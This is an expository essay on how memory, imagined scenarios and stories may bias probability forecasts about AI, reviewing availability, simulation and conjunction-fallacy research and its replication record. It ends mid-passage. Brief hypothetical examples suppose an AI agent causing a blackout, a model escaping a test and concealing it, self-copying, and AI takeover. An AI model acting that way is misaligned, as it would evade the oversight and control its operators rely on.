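# How remembered stories affect forecasts about AI

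## How memory and stories enter a judgement of probability

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a probability or a date, such as the chance that an AI system causes a disaster before 2040 or the year by which machines will be able to do every job. Most of these events have never happened, so there is no record of how often they do. In the early 1970s psychologists began to study how people estimate probabilities without such a record to consult. They concluded that an event tends to seem more likely when people can easily recall something similar, easily imagine it, or fit it into a coherent story. Their participants were mostly students, who judged things like the letters in English words or the names on a list. It is less clear whether these findings apply to the experts and machine-learning researchers who forecast AI.

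A forecaster might be asked whether a failure involving an AI system will cut off electricity to at least a million people within the next four years. The forecaster could start with a base rate, which is how often such events have happened. To use invented figures, suppose that blackouts of this size occur three times a year worldwide and that investigators trace one in thirty to automated control software. That makes 0.1 such events a year, or 0.4 over four years. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The forecaster would then adjust this figure, perhaps upwards if grid operators are handing more work to software.

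The other way to judge a probability is to imagine a story that ends in the event. For example, a forecaster might imagine that a grid operator gives an AI agent control of some switches. During a storm the agent misreads an alarm and disconnects the wrong lines, and the engineers on duty cannot override it in time to prevent a blackout. If each step seems to follow easily from the last, the blackout seems likely, and the forecaster picks a number to match that impression.

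The base rate also depends on judgement, because the forecaster has to choose which events to count. For an AI-caused blackout, these could be blackouts caused by software, failures of any new control technology, or accidents caused by AI of any sort, and each class gives a different number. It is hard to name any suitable class for the arrival of machines that outperform every human worker. A story may also contain information that the count leaves out, but people considering a particular case tend to ignore the count altogether.

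*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people who read a description of someone largely ignored how common that person's possible professions were. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Half the participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the odds in the group multiplied by how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. The fit is the same in both conditions, so the odds should differ by a factor of (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), about 5.4. The two sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. When they had no sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. When they read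 a sketch written to carry no information about the man's profession, both sets answered 0.5.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that this happened because people judged the probability by how much the sketch resembled an engineer. Memory and imagination can lead people to neglect a base rate in other ways too.

### The availability heuristic

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. Repetition strengthens associations in memory, so people easily recall things they meet often. People using the heuristic reason in the other direction, inferring from easy recall that something is frequent. They can estimate how easy recall would be without actually recalling examples. In one study, participants had seven seconds to guess how many members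 of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses correlated at 0.93 with the numbers that people actually produced.

Ease of recall is a poor guide to frequency when something else makes examples easy to find. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, although the latter are about twice as common in ordinary English text. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often in first or third place. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the five letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

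This is the textbook demonstration, but it is less secure than its fame suggests. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, addressed the objection that the five letters were an unrepresentative sample, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place. They ran three studies in German, using vowels as well as consonants, and asked about first and second place. Participants found it easier to produce words from their first letter, yet their frequency judgements broadly followed the real proportions, apart from a tendency to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones. The studies were not an exact replication because they changed the language and letter position, but they are evidence against a general rule that people mistake ease of recall for frequency.

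Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with names is more direct. They recorded four lists of 39 well-known people, at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. Of 99 listeners who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the more famous names, which was always the smaller group. Another 86 listeners wrote down the names they could remember. Their lists included an average of 12.3 very famous people, out of a possible 19, but only 8.4 of the other 20.

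### Ease of recall and the content recalled

*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990) pointed out that those recall figures have two possible explanations. The listeners may have gone by a feeling that the famous names came easily, or they may have remembered some names, noticed that most were women, and answered from that sample with no feeling involved. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a forecaster with a lopsided sample needs more examples, while one who trusts a feeling of ease needs to distrust it.

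To separate the effect of how much people recall from the effect of how easily they recall it, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Twelve examples are harder to recall than six, so the students who gathered more evidence of their own assertiveness also had more trouble finding it. Those who described 6 occasions afterwards rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on a ten-point scale, and those who described 12 rated it at 5.2. With unassertive behaviour the pattern reversed, with ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students produced a significant one. In a third, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe, the experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on distracting music. These participants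 judged themselves by how much they had recalled, and felt more assertive after twelve examples than after six.

Hundreds of studies copied the design. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 263 of them and found a medium-sized effect, a third to a half of which came through the feeling of ease. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish successful studies and leave failed ones unpublished. The re-analysis in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) gives large studies more weight than small ones, which reduces the corrected effect to practically zero. Two direct repetitions also failed, one with a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people and one by Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer with 661 participants. Most of Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer's other studies confirmed that the harder task felt harder but found no change in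 judgement.

A few of the stronger results concern matters on which people had no settled view, such as how expensive a shop is or what a trip to England is worth. Most adults, however, already have a firm opinion of how assertive they are. A feeling of ease may therefore influence someone who has never estimated the probability of an AI disaster, but not someone with years of practice in forming opinions about it, though this is a guess from a handful of studies. There is better evidence that people's estimates are influenced by what they recall than by how recalling it feels.

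### Schemas and scripts

Memory also adds things. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American folk tale, and reported in 1932 that they dropped or altered what was strange to them until the tale resembled the stories they knew. He explained this by schemas, which are stored patterns of how a kind of thing or event usually goes, and which fill gaps in what a person perceives, remembers or expects. *The Nature and Functions of Schemes* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) reviews the later theory, in which schemas are the higher-level structures through which old knowledge acts on new information.

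A script is a schema for a sequence of events. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea in the 1970s, partly to work out what a computer would need to know to understand a simple story. Someone who reads that a man ate at a restaurant assumes that he ordered and paid. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked people what happens during routine activities such as eating at a restaurant or visiting the dentist, and found that they largely agreed on the characters, the props, the actions and their order. When a story presented the steps out of order, readers tended to recall them in their usual order.

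People also remember steps that no one told them about. According to Schank and Abelson's 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, a reader stores a familiar kind of episode as a pointer to the general script, with a tag for whatever departed from it, and fills in the rest from the script at recall. This would explain a finding from several experiments, reported in *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*, that people often recall, or wrongly recognise, highly typical actions that were absent from the text.

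In the best-known demonstration, William Brewer and James Treyens had students wait briefly in a university office and later asked them what had been in it. Of the 30 students who wrote their answers down, nine listed books and three listed a filing cabinet, although the office contained neither, according to TIS Library's teaching summary, *Brewer & Treyens (1981)*. Such errors were few compared with correct memories, about 1.1 per person against 13.5. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that experimenters in studies like this one deliberately remove an object that everyone expects. In most academic offices, a person who guessed "books" would be right.

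Stories supply motives as well as sequences of events. Owens, Bower and Black (1979), in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, gave readers an account of a character's dull activities. Readers who knew what the character was worrying about, such as an unwanted pregnancy, misremembered many of the actions that the other readers did not.

All of these experiments concern the past. Applying them to forecasts assumes that people use the same patterns to predict what comes next as they do to fill gaps in memory. Someone who hears that an AI model went outside the limits of a test might fill in the rest with a familiar pattern of escape and concealment, although a badly configured test could also explain the facts.

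### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981) made that assumption explicit in *The Simulation Heuristic*. Their earlier work had dealt mainly with how people recall instances, and they now considered how people construct events they have never seen. They compared the process to running a simulation model. A person sets the starting conditions, fixes a target such as an American armed intervention in the Saudi oilfields, and looks for a path from one to the other. Someone using the simulation heuristic judges how probable an event is by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it.

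Their evidence came from stories about the past. In one, two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, share a car, get stuck in traffic and reach the airport half an hour late. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Both men had expected to miss their flights and did, yet 96% of students thought that Tees would be more upset, because he can more easily imagine having caught his.

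A second story showed which changes people find easy to imagine. In it, a Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car at a junction. Students were asked to complete his family's thought, "If only...". When Jones had taken an unusual route home, many students imagined him taking the usual one. When he had left work early and taken his usual route, they more often changed the time. No one remarked that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. Kahneman and Tversky found that people mostly imagined "downhill" changes, which restore the normal course of things, rather than "uphill" changes, which bring in something unlikely.

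A persuasive scenario, on this account, leads from the present to the target outcome through a series of plausible steps. Kahneman and Tversky suspected, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest step than on how many steps it has. But its probability falls with each uncertain step. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from those before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%, even though no single step looks doubtful. Adding steps can even make the outcome seem more likely, if they show a way to reach it that was hard to see. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

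People also overlook failures that have many small causes. A plan with twenty independent ways to go wrong, each with a 3% chance, fails about 46% of the time, but none of them makes a convincing story. Kahneman and Tversky therefore expected people to overrate events that could come about through a single plausible scenario and underrate events that could come about in many unlikely ways. They also expected a bias towards dramatic turning points over gradual change.

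This can make forecasts about AI too high or too low. A forecaster with a gripping scenario of sudden catastrophe may overestimate its probability, while one who cannot picture how a machine would do a scientist's job may underestimate the chance of that happening, because an event looks impossible when no scenario for it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman cited a study in which managers of flood plains seemed unable to imagine a flood larger than those they had lived through. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that one compelling scenario makes it harder to come up with others, particularly those with a different ending.

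Much of this was conjecture in 1981, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that research was lacking. In 1973 they had appealed to the reader's experience when they remarked that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely for a while. Experiments on whether imagining an event makes people judge it more likely had begun only in 1976.

### When the shortcuts work

In ordinary life, frequent things are usually easier to recall. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked 40 people in Germany how many deaths from each of a range of causes they could remember among family, friends and acquaintances. The totals correlated at 0.77 with national death rates. Remembered cases of disease correlated with new cases nationally at 0.61 for types of cancer and 0.43 for infectious diseases. Other participants, asked which of two causes of death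 was more common, were right 71.2% of the time, and most chose correctly once one cause was about ten times as common as the other.

Hertwig and colleagues also counted how often newspapers mentioned each risk, as a proxy for how easily its name comes to mind. Except for cancers, mentions predicted people's choices less well than remembered cases did. This again suggests that people rely more on what they remember than on how easily it comes to mind. The shortcut gets its accuracy from those remembered cases, since the deaths in a person's own circle are a small but fairly representative sample of all deaths.

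The sample can still mislead. In a 1978 American study described by Hertwig and colleagues, students estimated on average that road accidents killed about 350 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was about 1.5. The original researchers attributed the overestimate to the vividness of accidents but did not test that explanation separately.

People who forecast AI have a sound basis for their estimates when the event has happened often. Someone who has watched dozens of new models outscore their predecessors on standard tests has a real sample to recall. Neither an AI catastrophe nor full automation has ever happened, so whatever comes to mind must come from an argument, an analogy, a news report about a smaller event, or a story.

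### Three requirements for applying the findings to AI

It does not follow that AI forecasts suffer from these biases. Three things would have to be true.

**To show that remembered stories affect AI forecasts, a study has to find the effect in people who make those forecasts.** Students who judge names on a tape have no stake in the answer and little knowledge to set against a first impression. Machine-learning researchers have a stake and relevant knowledge, and professional forecasters may have a habit of looking for base rates. The clearest test would randomly assign researchers and forecasters to read a scenario, imagine one, or do neither, and then compare the probabilities they give. A correlation between finding a catastrophe easy to picture and thinking it likely is much weaker evidence, because the belief may have come before the picture.

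**The change in estimate has to come from ease or coherence, not from new information.** A scenario can contain an argument. If someone had never considered that an AI system might copy itself to other computers, they may be reasoning well when they raise their estimate after reading how it could. To separate the two, an experimenter can give one group the facts as a story and another group the same facts as a plain list. If the story changes estimates more, its form contributed to the change. The distracting music offers another check, because a judgement that rests on ease should shift when people have a reason to discount that ease.

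**A story's influence is harmful only if it makes forecasts worse.** A story that raises everyone's estimate does no harm if the estimates were too low before. Testing for harm requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, usually with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a story moves a forecast from 10% to 20%. The score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04 if the event fails to occur, but improves from 0.81 to 0.64 if it occurs. One event therefore proves very little, and a fair comparison takes many forecasts on questions whose outcomes are known. Forecasts of human extinction or of full automation decades from now cannot be scored yet, so any evidence that stories make them worse has to come from the same people's forecasts on nearer-term questions.

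## The 1976 election experiment and its successors

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine a win for either the challenger, Jimmy Carter, or President Gerald Ford, and then to predict the real outcome. Carroll (1978) reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* that students who had imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than those who had imagined Ford winning did. The students knew that the scenario was hypothetical, as Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*.

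The gap between the groups combines the effects of both instructions. Suppose that imagining a Carter win raised estimates of his chances from 50% to 55%, and imagining a Ford win lowered them from 50% to 45%. The groups would then differ by 10 percentage points, even though each instruction moved estimates by only 5.

Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory leaned towards the right answer by luck. An exercise like this still makes forecasts worse on average, because imagining a result gives no evidence about who will win. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says p + d or p − d, the expected Brier score is d² higher than if the forecaster had said p. A shift of 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 to the expected score, and a shift of 20 points adds 0.04. For comparison, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

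In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. According to Kitzmann and Mistele, the students attended the University of Pittsburgh and the team was their university's. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl, one of the prestigious games that follow the regular season. But imagining a good season had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record.

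Only one of these predictions changed, which is odd because both concern the same season. Perhaps the students could easily picture a bowl invitation, which is a single event, but had to work out a record from the team's opponents. The result could also be a fluke. If each of two measures has a 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance that at least one does is up to about 10%.

### Imagining, explaining and supposing

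Carroll was responding to an experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977), which Hirt and Markman (1995) describe in *Multiple Explanation*. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards thought the patient more likely to do what they had explained.

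One interpretation was that explaining an event creates causal links to it. Someone explaining a suicide might connect it to a lost job or an unhappy childhood in the case history. Those connections are still in mind when the person judges how likely the suicide is, but the person has made no such connections for facts that suggest a different outcome. Carroll thought the causal links might be unnecessary. On his account, the event seems more likely because it has become easier to imagine, as the availability heuristic predicts.

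To test this, Carroll asked some students in both experiments to explain the event as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. The effect therefore does not require telling people to explain the event, but causal links may still contribute to it. It is hard to imagine Ford winning an election without some thought of how he won, so students asked only to imagine the event may have explained it to themselves anyway.

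The experiment was also too small to show that explaining adds nothing, because it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Even if Carroll divided the 97 students evenly among the four combinations of candidate and task, each group had only about 24 people. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, explaining would have had to widen the gap between the Carter and Ford groups by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology.

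In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed experiments of both kinds and proposed another account. A person who explains or imagines an event temporarily assumes that it is true and checks how well it fits the evidence. This changes how the person represents the problem, what further information they look for and how they weigh it, in ways that favor the event over the alternatives. Koehler concluded that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it.

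The three accounts have different implications for forecasts about AI. If ease of imagining matters, a vivid film about a machine takeover should raise estimates more than a dry report on the same subject. If causal links matter, the report could have more influence than the film, as long as it explains how each step leads to the next. On Koehler's account, a forecaster may become more confident just by answering the question "Suppose that an AI system has taken over by 2040; how did it happen?", without any film or report.

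By 1995 Hirt and Markman considered the explanation effect robust. They cited experiments in which people explained the results of sporting events, theories about social behaviour, and their own future success at solving anagrams. In one, participants who had been asked to explain a theory were still more confident in it a week later. Asking people to explain a different outcome as well reduces the effect, and researchers have since tried this as a remedy.

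These experiments extended the finding to new events and tasks, which is evidence that it does not depend on one election. But they did not repeat Carroll's or Ross's procedure exactly, so they cannot show whether the original effects were as large as they first appeared. Some experiments that failed to find the effect may also be missing from the literature because of publication bias.

### From imagining to buying

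Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) applied Carroll's idea to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them, according to the summary in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985). Since few people want to be arrested, wishful thinking cannot explain both results.

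Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter then tested whether imagining something also changes what people do. They asked some homeowners to imagine watching cable television and enjoying its benefits, and gave others only information about the service. When the homeowners later had the chance to subscribe, about 47% of those who had imagined using cable did so, compared with about 20% of the others.

This is a large difference, and it came from people spending their own money. Participants in a laboratory may adjust their answers to fit what they think the experimenter hopes to find, but they are less likely to buy a subscription for that reason. However, the field test is better evidence that imagination influences behaviour than that it influences forecasts, because a purchase does not measure how likely the buyer thinks an event is. Imagining an evening in front of the television may have made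 cable more attractive without changing anyone's probability estimates.

Gregory, Burroughs and Ainslie (1985) hid the purpose of a later experiment in another way. Participants imagined being in a car accident and afterwards took a telephone call from what they thought was a consumer group. They agreed more with several statements about traffic safety than people who had imagined something irrelevant. This experiment also measured attitudes rather than probabilities.

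Predictions about one's own life can also influence the outcome. Hirt and Markman cite experiments in which explaining a future event changed people's later behaviour as well as their expectations. Someone who tries harder at anagrams after explaining why they will do well may be right to expect a better score. A forecaster who imagines an AI catastrophe has almost no influence over whether it happens, so this effect cannot justify a higher estimate.

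### Events that are hard to imagine

If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, trying to imagine something that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this by telling students about a disease. Some students read that its symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and frequent severe headaches, which most people have experienced in some form. Others read that the symptoms were a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease.

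Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms were unfamiliar, students who tried to imagine the disease thought it less likely than those who had only read about it. Both groups had the same list of symptoms, so how rare the symptoms sounded cannot explain why trying to imagine them lowered the estimate, even though an inflamed liver may sound rarer than a headache.

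This result supports Carroll's account over Koehler's. The students who tried to imagine having an inflamed liver were treating the disease as real, and on Koehler's account that alone should have raised their confidence. The result fits a causal account only if the students also found it hard to connect the unfamiliar symptoms to their own lives.

For AI, the direction of the bias would depend on the scenario. A forecaster can probably picture a criminal using a chatbot to help design a virus, since the story has a villain, a weapon and victims. It is harder to picture people gradually losing control of their institutions as they hand more and more decisions to software. If forecasters respond to this difficulty as students do, asking them to imagine these outcomes could raise their estimate for the virus and lower their estimate for the gradual loss of control, regardless of how likely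 each one is.

The two effects can also cancel in an average. Suppose 100 people each put the chance of some disaster at 10% and then try to imagine it. If the 50 who find this easy move to 15% and the 50 who find it hard move to 5%, the average is still 10%, even though everyone has changed their mind. An experiment that compares only the averages of two groups would find no effect. The researchers would also have to compare how widely the estimates vary and ask participants how easy they found the task.

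It may matter whether people have to picture an event in general or its consequences for themselves. In a pilot study for *I Can See Clearly Now*, an experiment on climate risks, participants found the two about equally easy to imagine for extreme temperatures, but not quite equally easy for floods. Most people have seen pictures of a flood, even if they have never thought about what one would do to their own home. Likewise, someone who can easily recall a film about a robot uprising may have no picture of how an AI disaster would affect their own town.

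### Ease against number of examples

Sherman and colleagues varied how hard it was to imagine one event, while Schwarz and colleagues varied how hard it was to remember many examples. In the Schwarz experiments, students rated themselves as less assertive after recalling 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling 6. Schwarz and colleagues suggested that difficult recall may lower probability judgements in the same way, but they did not measure any.

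Schwarz and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that people asked for 12 examples might run out of good ones, and that weak ones, such as asking a waiter for the bill, could undercut the impression left by the rest. They found that the longer lists did not end in weaker examples. Two judges rated the last two examples from a random selection of participants on a scale from 1 (very unassertive) to 11 (very assertive), and the ratings averaged 9.8 for lists of 12 and 9.4 for lists of 6.

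The evidence that participants relied on a feeling of ease is less clear. The music in the third experiment gave some participants an outside reason for finding the task easy or hard. In this group, those who recalled 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated their assertiveness at 4.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.9 for those who recalled 6.

That reversal could mean that participants ignored the feeling and judged by the number of examples. But as Schwarz and colleagues acknowledged, those with only 6 examples may have credited the music for their easy recall and rated themselves lower. Each of these groups had only 9 or 10 people. The argument also depends on 12 examples being harder to recall than 6, but participants in this experiment did not find them significantly harder.

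Converting each test result into a correlation, r, between the experimental condition and participants' ratings makes it possible to compare the original experiments with the two large repetitions that failed. An r of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The reported statistics give an r of about 0.29 for Schwarz and colleagues' first experiment and 0.21 for their second. The same calculation gives only about 0.03 for the nationally representative repetition, reported in *Moderation of Classic Social Psychological Effects by Demographics* (Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019), and 0.05 for the one by Groncki and colleagues.

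The American sample probably did not fail merely because it included people other than students. According to Replication Index, Krosnick described 12 repeated experiments in a talk about the project, and only the assertiveness study did not work. Groncki and colleagues also ran three experiments on eyewitnesses, whose confidence is closer to a probability judgement than a personality rating is. They varied how many reasons people gave for identifying a suspect, or how many examples they gave of having a strong or weak memory. Each experiment had more than 300 participants, and none showed an effect on confidence.

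The wider literature gives a more favourable estimate, but its reliability is disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, found an average r of 0.25 in studies with the standard design. Correcting for publication bias reduced this to between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the method. Replication Index objected that seven tiny samples, six from one unpublished dissertation, strongly influenced the correction. In its own analysis of 128 published tests, 83% were significant, but the pattern of their statistics suggested that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have been.

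The large replications deserve more weight than the average of many small studies, because a small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, and significant results are easier to publish. The effect on judgements of one's own assertiveness is probably close to zero. Few of the stronger studies concern the probability of future events.

The doubts do not necessarily apply to Carroll or to Sherman and colleagues. Their participants imagined an event rather than counting examples, so one effect could be real even if the other is not. However, Carroll's experiments were also small by present standards and date from a time when psychologists rarely registered their predictions in advance. The failed replications are a reason to run a large new version of the election experiment before assuming its result applies to forecasts about AI.

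### Who took part and what they imagined

The participants in the original studies were mostly students, apart from the homeowners in the cable experiment. Carroll's students probably had opinions about Carter and Ford, but they were not professional election forecasters.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge and personal involvement weaken the influence of ease of recall. Weingarten and Hutchinson found smaller effects among people with firm attitudes, and they counted participants with expertise in this group. They also describe two early papers in which people with a personal stake in the question relied on what they remembered rather than how easily it came to mind. In one, Rothman and Schwarz (1998) asked participants to list things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. People with no family history of the disease judged their risk to be lower when they had to list many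 examples, while those with a family history judged it to be higher.

AI researchers may resemble the people with a family history, since they care about the subject and know a good deal about it. If so, they would be less likely to rely on how easily examples come to mind, but a one-sided set of examples could still influence their estimates. Other psychologists have predicted the opposite, that people who think harder about a question will pay more attention to how easily their thoughts come. The published studies on involvement do not include AI researchers.

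The events were also unlike most of those in AI forecasts. The students had seen presidential elections and football seasons before, so they were imagining a familiar kind of event with a different winner. The contest, the arrest and the disease were events that participants could imagine happening to themselves. By contrast, a forecaster imagining AI systems replacing every human worker has to invent most of the details. Imagination could influence the forecaster's estimate more, because there is little experience to correct it. The event could also be so hard to imagine that the estimate falls.

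These studies also tested a single session of imagining, usually followed soon after by a judgement. Later experiments on personal events suggest that repetition strengthens the effect. People who work on AI risk may have imagined the same catastrophes for years, in conversations, papers and planning exercises. One more session might barely change their estimates, even if the earlier ones had changed them a great deal. An experiment that randomly assigns these people to imagine a catastrophe can measure the effect of that session, but not of the years before it.

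## Professional forecasters and detailed scenarios

Professional forecasters know more about the events they judge than the students in Carroll's election experiment did, and many have studied probability. Either kind of knowledge might protect them from a persuasive story. Psychologists have tested this on doctors, car mechanics, auditors, political experts and people who forecast for a living, often by checking whether their estimates obey a simple rule.

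### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that the probability of two events both happening is never higher than the probability of either one. Suppose that next year could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. A large bank fails in 50 of them, and in 20 of those 50 the failure follows a cyberattack. The probability of a failure is 5%, and the probability of an attack followed by a failure is 2%. Naming the attack excludes the 30 ways in which the bank fails for some other reason.

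The longer description can still seem more likely. Suppose a cyberattack of this kind happens in 25 of the 1,000 ways, including the 20 in which the bank then fails. The chance of a failure given an attack is 20 out of 25, or 80%. This conditional probability measures how strongly the attack leads to the failure, so it is high when the story makes sense. Someone impressed by the story's coherence may raise their estimate of the whole story toward 80%, although its probability is only 2%.

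Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule with a description of a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31 and outspoken, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes that answer fit her better.

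Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. In one version, people ranked eight statements about Linda, including the two that mattered. The conjunction fallacy was almost as common among 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced probability courses (85%) as among undergraduates with no statistical training (89%). In another version, people rated only the two statements. The error rate was still 82% among undergraduates, but it was only 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported that even experienced research psychologists, who used statistics in their work, put too much faith in small samples and greatly overestimated how often results would replicate.

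Knowledge of the subject did not help the 103 doctors whom Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1983. In one problem, the doctors ranked six possible symptoms or pairs of symptoms by how likely a woman with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. One item was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of doctors ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone.

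The experimenters asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptom, which would have made their ranking reasonable. Sixty said they had not. Another 24 doctors discussed their answers as a group, and most seemed surprised and dismayed to have made such an elementary mistake. The doctors' medical knowledge may have contributed to the mistake, because the pair of symptoms looks convincing only to someone who knows that shortness of breath is typical.

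### The 1982 test of forecasters

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations, both in 1983. Tversky and Kahneman did not report the size of each group.

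The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The forecasters who read the longer story gave a probability more than three times as high on average, even though that story required an extra event.

A second pair of questions produced a smaller gap. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller because anyone who considers a large fall in consumption will think of a price rise without being prompted. Three months earlier, students had made the same error. On average, they put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and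 the chance of a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood at 3.1%.

No individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version of each question. Many might have answered consistently if they had seen both versions, as most of the graduate students with statistical training did. But as Tversky and Kahneman pointed out, an analyst at work usually concentrates on one event and has little reason to notice that a broader event has received a lower probability.

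It is also unclear which group was wrong. The story may have made the average of 0.47% too high, or the forecasters who read only about a suspension may have failed to consider an invasion, making their average of 0.14% too low. An invasion was worth considering because Poland was under martial law at the time. If those forecasters overlooked it, the longer question supplied relevant information as well as a better story, and reading it might have improved a forecast of the suspension. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not that reading a scenario makes forecasts worse.

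Neither event happened in 1983, but we can't tell from this which estimate was more accurate, because that result was likely whether the chance was 1 in 700 or 1 in 200. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.47% gets a Brier score only about 0.00002 worse than a forecast of 0.14%. The difference can still matter for decisions. Someone who weighs costs against expected losses would pay up to $1.4 million to remove a 0.14% chance of losing $1 billion, and up to $4.7 million to remove a 0.47% chance.

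### How a cause makes an event seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman believed that the causal link between the two events produced the error. To test this, they described a man chosen at random from a health survey and asked 115 students which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% chose the pair. In another version, the man with the heart attack and the man over 55 were unrelated. The second man's age was just as uncertain but did not help explain the first man's heart attack, and only 29% chose the pair.

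A motive can have a similar effect. Students read about Mr P, a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was again under police investigation, and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the first possibility included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police.

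Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to raise estimates if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely on its own and was not obvious. The last condition fits the small effect of oil prices. It also suggests that some of the increase comes from reminding people of a possibility they had missed. If so, we would expect people to underestimate an event when nobody reminds them how it could happen.

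### Causes missing from a list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. It is particularly useful for technologies too new to have a long accident record. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how the layout of such a diagram affects people's estimates, using the example of a car that fails to start.

The three psychologists described the results again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They had given 93 students a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing, and their instructions warned that the remaining branches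 probably did not cover every possibility.
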